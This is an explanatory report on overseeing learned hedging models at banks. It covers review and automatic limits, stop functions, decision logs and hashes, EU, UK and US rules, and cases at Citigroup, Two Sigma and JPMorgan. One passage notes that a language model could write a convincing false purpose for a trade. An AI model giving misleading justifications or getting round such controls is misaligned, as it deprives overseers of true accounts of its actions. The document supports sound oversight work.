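A person can approve every trade in the swaption hedges that Ahmadi and Godin studied, which change once a month. This would also work for the allocation model that Benhamou and colleagues trained, which allows a day for each change. But reviewing just one hedge a day for each of 400 option positions would take 6.7 hours at a minute per hedge. In a minute, a reviewer can compare two numbers but can't find out why they differ. If a desk requires approvals at that speed, its reviewers will sign every hedge with very little scrutiny.

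Reviewing exceptions lets a person spend her time where a check has already found something odd. But she sees only the kinds of fault that someone thought to check for. A small bet on a rising market may never trigger an alert, so the bank should also give her a few hedges picked at random. She can study those after trading closes, when she has more time.

A supervisor who watches the whole book rather than single trades should look mainly at exposure, because profits and losses reveal a fault too slowly. If a fault leaves the bank long 46 units of the index, the typical gain or loss over five minutes is about 7, which is easy to miss among the ordinary gains and losses of 400 positions. The risk system shows the 46 units at once if it uses a different price source from the model. But a sound model may deliberately depart from the Black-Scholes hedge, so the supervisor needs to know what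 gap is normal for it.

People react slowly compared with the model. If it re-hedged 400 positions every second and the supervisor needed 30 seconds to notice a fault and stop it, the model would make 12,000 more decisions in the meantime. An automatic limit has to keep the damage small until she acts:

most units traded per minute = largest tolerable mistaken position / minutes needed to stop

A bank that can tolerate a mistaken position of 300 units and needs five minutes to stop the model should let it trade no more than 60 units a minute. But the same limit slows sound hedges when the market moves suddenly. If the bank owns a thousand calls like the one in the running example and the index falls from 100 to 97, the Black-Scholes hedge shrinks by 147 units, which would take about two and a half minutes to trade.

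### What waiting costs

While a reviewer considers a hedge, the bank keeps the exposure that the hedge should remove. With volatility at 20%, the index typically moves by 0.064 points in one minute, 0.14 in five minutes and 0.49 in an hour, if its daily movement is spread evenly over trading hours. Multiplying the missing part of the hedge by these figures gives the typical gain or loss from waiting. The table shows this gain or loss for a thousand calls. The last row assumes that the market moves three times as fast as usual after the fall and implied volatility stays at 20%.

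| Situation | Missing hedge | One minute | Five minutes | One hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine re-hedge after five quiet minutes | 7 units | 0.4 | 1 | 3 |
| New calls with no hedge yet | 516 units | 33 | 74 | 255 |
| After a fall in the index from 100 to 97 | 147 units | 27 | 61 | 212 |

The amounts can be gains as easily as losses, so waiting adds risk without necessarily costing money on average. For routine re-hedges the added risk is trivial, so the bank could let a reviewer take several minutes. After the fall, a one-minute wait adds about 60 times as much risk, and the reviewer is likely to have more alerts. If the bank plans its staffing around quiet days, reviews will take longest when delay adds the most risk.

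A proposed hedge also goes out of date while it waits for approval. If the model calculated the hedge at an index price of 100 and the reviewer approves it when the index is at 99, the bank trades on a stale price even though its data feed is working. The program should recalculate the hedge after approval and request approval again only if the hedge has changed by more than a set amount.

### Stopping a hedge leaves the risk behind

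If a speculative model goes wrong, a bank can cancel its orders and close its positions, which removes the market risk the model created. A hedging model protects another position the bank holds, and that position remains after the model stops. Closing the model's trades would remove the protection.

Suppose a bank has sold a thousand calls like the one in the running example. The calls lose it money if the index rises, so it holds 516 units of the index as a hedge. The table shows the bank's profit or loss if the model stops and the index then moves suddenly before anyone can trade, with implied volatility unchanged.

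| Change in the index | Bank keeps the 516 units | Bank has closed the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −870 | +2,230 |
| −3 | −220 | +1,330 |
| +3 | −220 | −1,760 |
| +6 | −820 | −3,920 |

Freezing the hedge is clearly safer than closing it, but only for a while. The frozen hedge loses money whichever way the index moves, because the right hedge changes and the bank's holding doesn't. The loss is roughly

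½ × Γ × (change in the index)²

for each call, where Γ (gamma) is 0.049. It roughly quadruples when the move doubles. A bank that can accept a loss of 100 on the thousand calls can leave the hedge frozen until the index has moved by about two points, which is more than it moves on a typical day. With one day left to expiry, gamma is about 0.38 for a call at the strike, and a move of only 0.7 points would cause the same loss. The bank should therefore limit a freeze by the size of the market move, with a tighter limit for options close to expiry.

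A bank that owns the calls, as in the running example, instead gains from a sudden move in either direction while its hedge is frozen, though the options lose a little value each day. A freeze is therefore much less urgent to resolve for bought options than for sold ones.

During a longer interruption, a person or another program has to keep adjusting the hedge. The Black-Scholes hedge is the obvious choice because traders know its weaknesses, but it needs an index price and an implied volatility. If the bank stopped the model because one of those feeds failed, the formula will go wrong too unless it has its own source. The formula also ignores trading costs, so the bank needs a rule for how often to adjust the hedge. Switching to the formula also costs money.

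Returning to the previous version of the model helps if the latest retraining introduced the fault, but not if the market has changed, because the older version was trained on even older data.

A trader can also take over by hand. She can't recalculate 400 hedges every five minutes, but if all the options are on the same index, she can add up their deltas and offset the total with one trade in index futures. That removes most of the exposure to the index in minutes, but not the exposure to volatility, and she has to trade again as the deltas change. This fallback depends less than the others on software that may have failed, so a desk should rehearse it even if it plans to use the Black-Scholes hedge.

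### How Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm typed a number into the wrong box when entering an order. Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the order was a hedge. A client wanted to sell futures on the MSCI World share index, which would leave Citigroup exposed to a falling market, so the trader planned to offset part of the European exposure by selling $58 million of European shares.

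The trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of shares worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended size. One field on the screen should have revealed the mistake by showing the basket's value, but a data feed had failed and the system used a price of −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected except for the minus sign.

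The system then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were for hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were for soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The warning about the total value was at the bottom of the list, and it showed only that the system could not find the value because market data were missing. The trader then clicked "OK" in a last window that did show the total, about $196 billion.

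| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system refused | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution system suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Remained free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

An execution algorithm split the orders into small pieces to sell over the day. In just under 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

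The automatic controls stopped most of the basket, but the people responsible for monitoring it did not stop the rest. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave for a UK public holiday. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds and did not escalate them. Its staff called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. The PRA found that a second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

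The trader found the mistake with one look at the net exposure in the risk system, which showed a quickly growing short position of $800 million when it should have shown a long position of $1.075 billion. Several hundred alerts had not revealed the mistake. The trader then needed about three minutes and several attempts to cancel the orders.

The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The limit on each share order was $2 billion, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the incident. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by 15%. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% reduction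 for settling.

The PRA also described a smaller incident from May 2018, when the response to an alert caused a loss. A Citigroup trading desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to move a client's position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring staff saw only the rejected purchase, so they split it in two and bought 2 million shares before the auction closed, with no matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring system did not link related orders or put the largest first. A hedge that combines shares with options could fail in the same way if a reviewer released one order and left the other blocked.

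Neither incident involved an AI model choosing a hedge. A person made the mistake in 2022, and the execution algorithm worked as Citigroup expected, so we can't use the case to judge how often a learned model makes bad decisions or whether explanations help people notice them. It is evidence about the controls that come after a decision, because an order from a model can pass through the same blocks, alerts and monitoring teams as one from a person. If those teams missed a basket thousands of times too large, a bank shouldn't count on similar teams to notice a hedge that is 9% too small. A limit on order size wouldn't catch the smaller error either, so the bank needs to compare the whole book's exposure with the exposure it expects.

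The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time instead of following a trade through all of them. A bank that introduces a hedging model should use a test environment to send deliberately faulty data through the whole chain, from the price feed to the execution algorithm, and see who finds out and how long it takes.

### Rules on automated trading in the EU and the UK

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, sets the detailed requirements for automated trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in financial markets. The UK has kept its own copy. RTS 6 doesn't mention AI, but it applies to any computer algorithm that sets the terms of an order, such as its timing or size.

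| Subject | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the algorithm away from live systems, including for stressed markets, and have a person designated by senior management authorise its use |
| Limits before launch | Cap the number of instruments and trading venues, the size and number of orders, and the positions |
| Pre-trade controls | Block orders with unusual prices, values or volumes, and limit the number of messages |
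| Repeated trades | Disable the system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person switches it back on |
| Monitoring | Have both the trader and an independent risk function watch in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| Stop function | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Continuity | Plan how to shut down without disrupting the market and how to manage the remaining orders and positions |

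The five-second rule applies to the alert, and the human response has to follow "as soon as possible". Citigroup's covering desk received its 284 alerts almost immediately, so faster alerts would not have helped. The rule on repeated trades can stop a hedging model partway through the day. If a firm allowed 50 repetitions, a model that re-hedges every five minutes would switch off a little over four hours into the trading day and leave the book without further adjustments. The firm should choose a limit that fits the hedging schedule and have the fallback hedge start automatically when the model stops.

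Under RTS 6, cancelling orders and managing positions are separate duties, which suits hedging. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, says in its published answers that a single decision should be enough to withdraw all of a firm's orders "or any subset of them". A hedging desk should use the option to withdraw only some orders to stop a faulty model without cancelling the orders of the fallback that replaces it.

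ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) states that these rules still apply when a trader approves each of the model's orders, because the algorithm has determined the order's terms. The briefing isn't binding, but it guides how national regulators interpret the rules. Its conclusion is also right, because a person who approves one hedge a minute adds little control.

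Several of its recommendations would have helped in the Citigroup case. Traders should not be able to override hard blocks or get around them by splitting an order. Limits should apply to the whole order as well as to the pieces an execution algorithm sends. Soft blocks should require some effort to dismiss, such as retyping the order's details, and repeated soft blocks should alert the monitoring staff. ESMA also says that the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders and that an IT department lacks the standing to challenge them, so a bank can't satisfy the monitoring rule by giving the second screen to either one.

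In the briefing, ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of signals from neural networks and reinforcement learning when they set pre-trade controls. It says firms should consider testing again after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. A bank that retrains its hedging model every week should therefore compare each new version with the last one it fully tested, as well as with last week's. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, but doesn't say what kind of explanation would be good enough.

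Firms seem to be better at installing controls than at understanding them. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all of them had adequate pre-trade controls. But compliance staff at some firms didn't understand well how the controls worked, and some firms tested their algorithms in too narrow a range of simulated markets. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some didn't understand well how the supplier had developed them. In some cases a few people had to handle a large number of alerts about possible market abuse. Alerts about bad hedges have a different purpose but create the same staffing problem.

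The FCA asked two of the firms for attestations to make sure they made the required progress (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025). The review covered a small sample and didn't assess AI-driven hedging, so a bank shouldn't take the good result on pre-trade controls as evidence about its own controls.

### Hedges that the rules don't reach

The order controls in RTS 6 apply to orders that a firm sends to a trading venue, such as an exchange. A bank also hedges by negotiating directly with another bank, for example to buy an unusual option or agree a long-dated swap. If no order goes to a venue, the price limits, size limits and stop function in RTS 6 don't appear to apply, even if a model chose the trade. The same should be true when one desk passes its risk to another desk in the same bank. If a model hedges with both a private swap and exchange-traded futures, the controls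 would cover only the futures.

An algorithm that only suggests a trade can also fall outside the rules, because ESMA doesn't count the trade as algorithmic if a person sets the order's terms and the execution isn't algorithmic. If the trader copies the model's 0.470 into an execution algorithm, the rules apply. ESMA still expects firms outside RTS 6 to prevent mistaken orders, with measures such as size limits and warnings about old data.

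Two banks may take hours or days to negotiate a private trade, so a person has time to check the inputs, compare the hedge with a benchmark and ask other desks what they hold. However, one such trade can be as large as thousands of exchange orders combined and last for years. Once the banks have agreed on it, either one can get out only by negotiating with the other or finding an offsetting trade. Having a person approve every trade before the bank commits to it is therefore the right form of supervision here.

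## What records allow a hedge to be judged after execution?

An internal auditor can spend days reviewing a hedge that the trader had seconds to check, but she has to rely on the records the bank stored at the time. If the bank kept only the executed trade, she can't tell whether the hedge was meant to save on trading costs or resulted from a stale price.

Suppose the bank owns 40 of the calls in the running example and has no hedge yet. The Black-Scholes hedge is to sell 20.64 units of the index, and the model proposes selling 18.80. The decision log should contain enough information for someone outside the trading desk to replay the decision, which means running the same model on the same inputs and getting 18.80 again.

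| Record | Entry in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data, with source and times | Index at 100.00, published at 10:00:00, received at 10:00:01 | Was the price current? |
| Model and code version | A fingerprint of the weights, settings and code | Was this the approved policy? |
| Inputs after processing | Moneyness 1.00, volatility 0.20, 60 days left, no existing hedge | Did the software prepare the data correctly? |
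| Proposed hedge | Sell 18.80 units | What did the model choose? |
| Changes made by limits | None | Did the model or a cap set the size? |
| Execution | Sold 18.80 units at 99.98, with fees of 0.09 | What did the trade cost? |
| Explanation shown | Gap of −0.046 per call, attributed mainly to volatility | What could the trader have known? |
| Human action | Approved at 10:00:40 because a second price source agreed | Who could have stopped the order, and why did they let it go? |

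The log needs both the raw data and the processed inputs because a fault can arise between them. For example, the software may read a volatility of 20% as 20 instead of 0.20 even when the data feed and the network are both working properly. The log also needs to show when the exchange published each price and when the bank received it. A price published at 9:40 and received at 10:00 looks current if the log holds only the second time.

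The bank should store the explanation the trader saw. SHAP values can change with the reference set and from run to run, so an auditor who recalculates them a month later may get reasons that nobody saw at the time. The bank should record approvals as well as interventions, because otherwise the auditor can't tell a trader who checked the hedge and accepted it from one who never looked. A reason the trader enters with the approval is better evidence than one given after a loss.

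Storing these records costs little. The bank that makes 31,200 decisions a day could keep 100 numbers for each one in about 25 megabytes a day, or roughly 31 gigabytes over five years. Full market data take more space, but the bank needs to store them only once per round rather than for every option.

### Why a replay can fail

Data suppliers correct their mistakes, so a price in today's database may differ from the one the model received. If the model traded on a stale price of 99.07 and the supplier has since replaced it with 100, a replay with the corrected price gives a different hedge. The auditor might then suspect that someone had altered the model, when the fault was in the price feed.

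If a bank overwrites a network's old weights when it retrains it, an auditor can no longer reproduce the earlier hedges. Many programs also standardise each input by subtracting its recent average and dividing by its standard deviation, and retraining can change both figures. If volatility is 20%, the average 16% and the standard deviation 4%, the network receives 1.0. If the average later rises to 18% and the standard deviation to 5%, the same volatility becomes 0.4. An auditor who runs the old network with the new figures will therefore get a different hedge from the one it originally produced.

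The position the model started from can also be wrong. If the market filled only part of yesterday's order and the bank's system had not yet recorded this, the model used a position the bank didn't have. A reviewer needs that position to replay the model's decision, and the true position to find the fault.

Some models, including most language models, have a random component, so a replay may give a different result unless the bank switches that component off or stores the random numbers. Even then, computers that add the same numbers in a different order can get results that differ in the last decimal places. This rarely matters, but a model with a no-trade threshold of 0.05 units will trade if the proposed change is 0.0500001 and do nothing if it is 0.0499999. The bank should log the proposed change before it applies the threshold, and decide in advance how closely a replay must match the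 original.

A fund that buys its model from a supplier may be unable to replay a past hedging decision unless its contract gives it access to old versions of the model. If the supplier has withdrawn the version that made the decision, the fund can examine only the stored inputs and outputs.

A successful replay shows that the log contains enough information to reproduce the hedge, but the hedge may still not have been sensible, because a faulty model will make the same error in the replay.

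### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

The version name in a log proves little if people can change the model without changing the name. In September 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged a former modeller at the investment firm Two Sigma with fraud. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023 he secretly altered at least fourteen models that forecast the performance of securities. He allegedly told the firm that the models produced unique forecasts, but his changes had made them largely copy those of other Two Sigma models.

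According to the complaint, Two Sigma then traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended. This cost certain clients at least $165 million, which the firm repaid. Prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day. Mint's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* reports that, according to the indictment, the firm had approved the models before he changed their parameters, and that his pay for 2022 was $23 million.

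These are allegations, and the modeller has denied responsibility for the losses. In a 2023 court filing, he blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. According to Mint, the SEC said earlier in 2025 that Two Sigma took four years to address staff warnings that many employees had unrestricted access to a database of model parameters. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties to settle those claims.

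Whoever was to blame, the case shows why a bank needs to record more than the code version. If the parameters are in a separate database, someone can change the model's behaviour without touching the code. A better record is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the weights, parameters and code together. Changing any of them gives a different string. The program can compare this string with the one the validator stored at approval, and switch to the fallback hedge if they differ. The validator's copy has to be stored where the model's builders can't edit it.

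A hash shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. To check, the auditor can run the approved and altered versions on the same inputs and compare their hedges. She should also compare the bank's models with one another. If two hedging models have become near copies, the bank has less protection against a fault in either one than it thinks.

### Auditing the example after a loss

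By the next day the index has fallen from 100 to 99 and the 40 calls have lost 21.00. The Black-Scholes hedge would have gained 20.64, leaving a loss of 0.36. The model's hedge gained 18.80, leaving a loss of 2.20. The difference of 1.84 equals the hedge gap of 0.046 times the 40 calls times the one-point fall.

To find out where the rest of the loss came from, the auditor can split it up with an approximation. Before trading costs, the result for each call is

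result ≈ ½Γ(dS)² + θ + ν dσ − g dS

where dS is the change in the index, dσ the change in implied volatility and g the hedge gap. Gamma (Γ) and vega (ν) are as before, and theta (θ) is the change in the call's value as one day passes, here about −0.027. The formula leaves out the part of the index move that the Black-Scholes hedge offsets.

| Source of profit or loss | Calculation for 40 calls | Amount |
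|---|---|---|
| Change in delta as the index moved | 40 × ½ × 0.049 × 1² | +0.98 |
| Passing of one day | 40 × −0.027 | −1.08 |
| Fall in implied volatility from 20% to 19.96% | 40 × 0.162 × −0.04 | −0.26 |
| *Result with the Black-Scholes hedge* | | *−0.36* |
| Hedge gap | 40 × 0.046 × −1 | −1.84 |
| *Result with the model's hedge* | | *−2.20* |
| Execution at 99.98 instead of 100.00 | 18.80 × −0.02 | −0.38 |
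| Fees | 18.80 × −0.005 | −0.09 |
| *Total* | | *−2.67* |

The hedge gap caused most of the loss, but the auditor should consider it alongside the change in volatility. If the model sold less because it predicted that volatility would rise as the index fell, the predicted rise was about 0.285 percentage points, which would have added 1.85 to the value of the calls and offset the loss from the gap. Volatility fell slightly instead, so the reason for the smaller hedge did not hold that day, although it may hold on most days.

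She also cannot blame the model for the trading costs, because the Black-Scholes hedge would have been larger and, at the same price and fees, would have cost 0.52 instead of 0.47. The times in the log also help explain the poor execution price. If the index stood at 99.99 when the trader approved the order, half of the 0.38 came from the 40 seconds he took to decide.

The approximation works for a one-point fall with 60 days left, but it can fail near expiry. With one day left, a call at the strike is worth about 0.42 and can't lose more than that. If the index suddenly falls by three points, delta and gamma together predict a gain of 0.21, but the call loses almost all its value. In such cases, the auditor should reprice the call with the full formula, changing the index, the date and the volatility one at a time. The order affects the amount attributed to each, as it does in the calculation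 of Shapley values, so the bank should fix the order in advance. It should also report any remainder the split doesn't explain, since a large one may mean that a price is wrong or a trade is missing.

### Why one loss proves little

Suppose a book makes 0.05 more per day on average with a learned hedge than with the benchmark, and the daily difference has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the learned hedge will still do worse on 46% of days and in about a third of months.

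The number of days that the bank needs to detect the advantage is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 / 0.05)² = 784

The 1.96 comes from a test at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size. Reaching that chance takes about three years of trading. After one year, it is only about 35%. A bank that retrains its model every year will therefore replace each version long before it knows whether that version was better. It can combine the results of several versions, but that tests its training method rather than the model in use.

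The calculation also assumes the days are independent. If each day's difference has a correlation of 0.1 with the next day's, the bank needs about 960 days. Hedging more options on the same index does little to reduce that number, because their results depend on the same market moves. If the policy is meant to limit losses on the worst 5% of days, 784 days include only about 39 such days.

The auditor can learn more quickly by testing the reason for the hedge instead of its profit. In the example, that reason is the expected rise in volatility of 0.285 points per index point. With 60 days of data, she can estimate that figure to within roughly 0.06 to 0.09, depending on how closely volatility follows the index. If the estimate is close to zero, the risk manager has grounds to restore the larger hedge years before profits and losses could show whether to do so. This test is impossible if nobody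 knows the reason for the hedge, which is a practical argument for explaining the gap before the model trades.

She can answer several other questions the same day because they don't depend on the outcome: whether the price was current, whether the hash matches the approved version, whether a replay gives 18.80 units, and whether the position stayed within its limits. In the example, the bank followed its own rules even though it lost money. The gap was large enough to need a trader's approval, and the log contains one with a reason.

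### Rules that require a hedge to have a purpose

An auditor also has to know what a trade was for, because a short position in the index can be a hedge or a bet. The distinction has legal force in the United States, where the Volcker Rule bans banks from most trading for their own profit but exempts hedges that reduce risk. eCFR's *Permitted risk-mitigating hedging activities* gives the exemption's text as of June 2026, in the version the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation enforces.

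A bank with significant trading assets and liabilities has to show that a hedge "is designed to reduce" one or more specific, identifiable risks of identified positions, both when the hedge begins and at each adjustment. The hedge must not create a significant new risk that the bank leaves unhedged. The bank needs written policies on which instruments and strategies each desk may use, independent testing of whether those instruments and strategies can be expected to reduce the risk, and continuing review. It must also not pay the people who hedge in a way that rewards trading for profit.

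Some learned policies meet these conditions more easily than others. The smaller hedge in the running example leaves part of the call's risk in place, which is easier to defend than adding a new risk. It would be harder to justify the swaption policy that took a large exposure to the curvature of interest rates to earn a premium, or the allocation model that Benhamou and colleagues trained to maximise net profit. The condition on pay applies to people, not to a model's reward, but a bank would look inconsistent if it forbade its traders to seek profit and then trained a model to do so.

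The rule requires a separate written record for only some hedges. For these, the bank must record the risk, the strategy and the responsible desk when it makes the trade, and keep the records for at least five years.

| Hedge by a bank with significant trading | Separate record needed? |
|---|---|
| A desk hedges its own positions with methods named in its written policies | No |
| A desk hedges its own positions with an instrument or strategy its policies don't name | Yes, unless the exception applies |
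| One desk hedges another desk's positions | Yes, unless the exception applies |
| A hedge covers the combined positions of two or more desks | Yes, unless the exception applies |

The exception applies when the instrument is on a written, pre-approved list, the desk commonly uses it for that type of hedge, and the trade is within pre-approved limits. *Volcker 2.0*, the 2019 revision, eased these duties. According to *SPST-0184 Volcker 2.0 Revisions Final Rule 2019*, the agencies expected the change to save an average of 20 hours per response.

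An option desk that uses a model to hedge its own calls with index futures therefore doesn't need 31,200 separate statements a day if its policies name the futures and the strategy. Naming the learned policy too would be sensible, since the rule mentions techniques and strategies as well as instruments. A central desk that uses one model to hedge the whole bank falls into the last row of the table. A learned model can also help most there, because risks from different desks partly cancel.

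Hedge accounting lets a company report the gains and losses on a hedge in the same period as those on the position it protects. Both IFRS 9, the international standard for financial instruments, and Topic 815 of the US accounting standards require formal documentation when the hedge begins, so the company can't wait for the result before deciding which trades were hedges. The company must identify the hedging instrument, the hedged position and the risk, state its objective, and explain how it will assess whether the hedge works. Under IFRS 9, it must also explain how it determines the hedge ratio.

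An option desk does not need hedge accounting if it already reports the calls and the hedge at market value, with changes in value going through profit. Hedge accounting matters more to a company that uses a model to hedge its own debt or future purchases. The company could document the model's objective, its approved version and the range of hedge ratios it may choose, but a ratio that changes every few minutes would fit awkwardly into documentation written for a stable relationship.

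### Can a model state its own purpose?

The output "sell 18.80 units" can't meet these requirements, because it includes neither the risk nor the strategy. A program can add much of the missing information, such as which calls the bank owns, which desk sent the order and which risk measure the policy was trained on. The text of the Volcker exemption doesn't require a person to write a new statement for every trade, so a bank could plausibly have a person write one for a whole class of hedges and let the program attach it to each order.

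A person still has to write down the hedge's purpose. The people who chose the risk measure, the simulator and the permitted instruments decided what the policy is for, but a network trained on those choices doesn't record them separately. Feature attribution doesn't supply a purpose either. A large Shapley value for volatility shows that volatility affected the trade, which would be true of both a hedge and a bet on volatility. A language model could write a convincing purpose for either one, so its text wouldn't show a bank why the trade was made.

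A useful statement about a hedging policy is specific enough for an auditor to test, unlike a claim that it "manages market risk". In the running example, a risk manager might write that the policy sells index units against calls the bank owns, to reduce the average of the worst 5% of losses. She could add that it may sell up to 0.06 fewer units per call than the Black-Scholes hedge because volatility tends to rise when the index falls, and that it should take no position when there are no calls to hedge. The auditor can then check the logged differences from the Black-Scholes hedge, estimate how volatility moves with the index, and run the policy with no calls to hedge.

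### JPMorgan's costly hedge

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers can repay. People rather than a trained model ran the portfolio, which the bank had described as a hedge against a downturn in credit markets. The first version of the Volcker exemption did not appear until January 2014. If the bank had been required to name the positions and risks each trade was meant to hedge, a reviewer could have compared the size of the portfolio with the size of the risk it was supposed to offset.

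The penalties that followed were largely about controls. Under a settlement with several regulators in September 2013, JPMorgan had to pay $920 million. This included a $300 million fine from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC (2013) said the bank's controls had failed to identify and prevent the trading. The SEC (2013) charged JPMorgan with lacking the controls to stop traders from fraudulently overvaluing investments to hide hundreds of millions of dollars in losses. The SEC also faulted senior managers for not telling the board's audit committee about the severe breakdowns.

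An SEC order describes how JPMorgan's records failed. The valuation control group that was supposed to check the traders' prices was ineffective, which is partly why the bank didn't detect and report its full first-quarter losses. The bank's quarterly report stated that its disclosure controls were effective. Over the next few months, the bank tried to reduce the portfolio's risk, and the losses grew to nearly $6 billion.

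False valuations would also mislead an auditor of a learned hedge. Suppose a trader in the running example values each of the 40 calls 0.05 too high after the index falls. This hides 2.00 of the 2.20 loss. An auditor who calculates implied volatility from the false price also gets about 20.27% instead of 19.96%. Volatility then appears to have risen by 0.27 points as the index fell by one, close to the 0.285 that would justify the model's smaller hedge. Even with a complete log and a perfect replay, the auditor would conclude that the model had been right, unless the option prices in the log came from someone outside the desk.

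## What do supervisors expect of firms that use such models?

The Volcker exemption and the hedge accounting rules apply to trades, but supervisors also have expectations about the models that choose the trades. In the United States, these expectations changed on 17 April 2026, when the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC) issued joint guidance on model risk, the potential for loss from decisions based on a wrong or misused model. It replaced SR 11-7, which US banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

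The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the two versions. The main differences for a hedging desk are as follows.

| Subject | SR 11-7 | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | At least $1 billion in assets | More than $30 billion in assets |
| Theories that a model may apply | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical | Statistical, economic or financial, and the method must be complex |
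| Basis of effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing |
| Validation | Detailed procedures and separate reporting lines | Three broad components, with methods left to the bank |

### How much checking does a hedging model need?

Under SR 26-2, how much checking a model needs depends largely on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and a bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. The agencies generally consider models that manage financial risk to be riskier than others, so a hedging model gets a high rating for purpose even if its portfolio is small.

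A hedging model's exposure can change quickly. Suppose a bank owns a thousand calls like the one in the running example and introduces the model gradually, executing only a quarter of the hedge gap. The model then determines 11.5 units of a hedge of about 500, so the bank might argue for lighter checks. A bank may need only to list a model it considers immaterial, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. Raising the share to the whole gap is such a condition, so the bank should complete the full validation before doing so.

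Inherent risk, which is separate from materiality, comes from a model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data. Deep hedging's inherent risk is also high, because the hedge depends heavily on the simulator and historical data contain few crises. Misuse can make even a sound model risky. For example, a bank that used a policy trained on bought calls to hedge sold ones would be extending it beyond its original purpose. The guidance calls for further analysis and a review of the controls in such cases.

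The agencies also advise banks to assess their models together, since several may rely on the same assumption. In 2022, for example, Zernikov's network, its distilled formula and the classical correction all performed worse than Black-Scholes for the same reason. If a bank had approved all three and used each on a different desk, they would have failed at the same time.

Effective challenge is critical review by experts with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed. For a learned hedging policy, the reviewer should be able to retrain it with different costs and keep it out of live trading if she finds a fault. Her pay should not depend on the desk's profits.

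SR 26-2 is less strict than SR 11-7 about where a model's validator sits in the organisation. The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends on its rigor "rather than on organizational structure". JPMorgan's losses in 2012 partly support this view, since the bank's separate group for checking traders' prices was ineffective. But a validator who reports to the head of the trading desk has an obvious reason to approve a profitable model, so a bank would be unwise to treat the change as permission to merge validation with trading.

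### Validating a policy that has no right answer

Validation normally comes before a model's first use. It starts with conceptual soundness, which means examining the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, and the developers' tests. The agencies accept that the theory behind some models is hard to evaluate, and that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical.

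This helps a bank that uses a neural network to hedge. No theory leads directly to 0.470, but a validator can compare the policy with the Black-Scholes hedge, or run it in a simulated market where she knows the best hedge. She could also use Shapley values. The guidance doesn't rank these kinds of evidence, but a comparison with a known answer should count for more than Shapley values.

SR 26-2 also doesn't call for banks to explain a model's individual decisions, so a bank could follow all of it and still be unable to establish why the model sold 0.470 units on a particular morning.

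The second component, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened. This is straightforward for a model that predicts loan defaults, because the bank can count the defaults. Nobody observes the correct hedge for a call, so the validator could instead compare the model's profit or loss with the benchmark's, but that comparison takes years to become informative.

Testing the assumption behind the hedge gap is quicker. In the running example, the assumption is that implied volatility rises by about 0.285 percentage points for each one-point fall in the index. The bank could decide in advance to review the model if a 60-day estimate of this figure drops below 0.15. The guidance mentions such performance thresholds but leaves the numbers to the bank.

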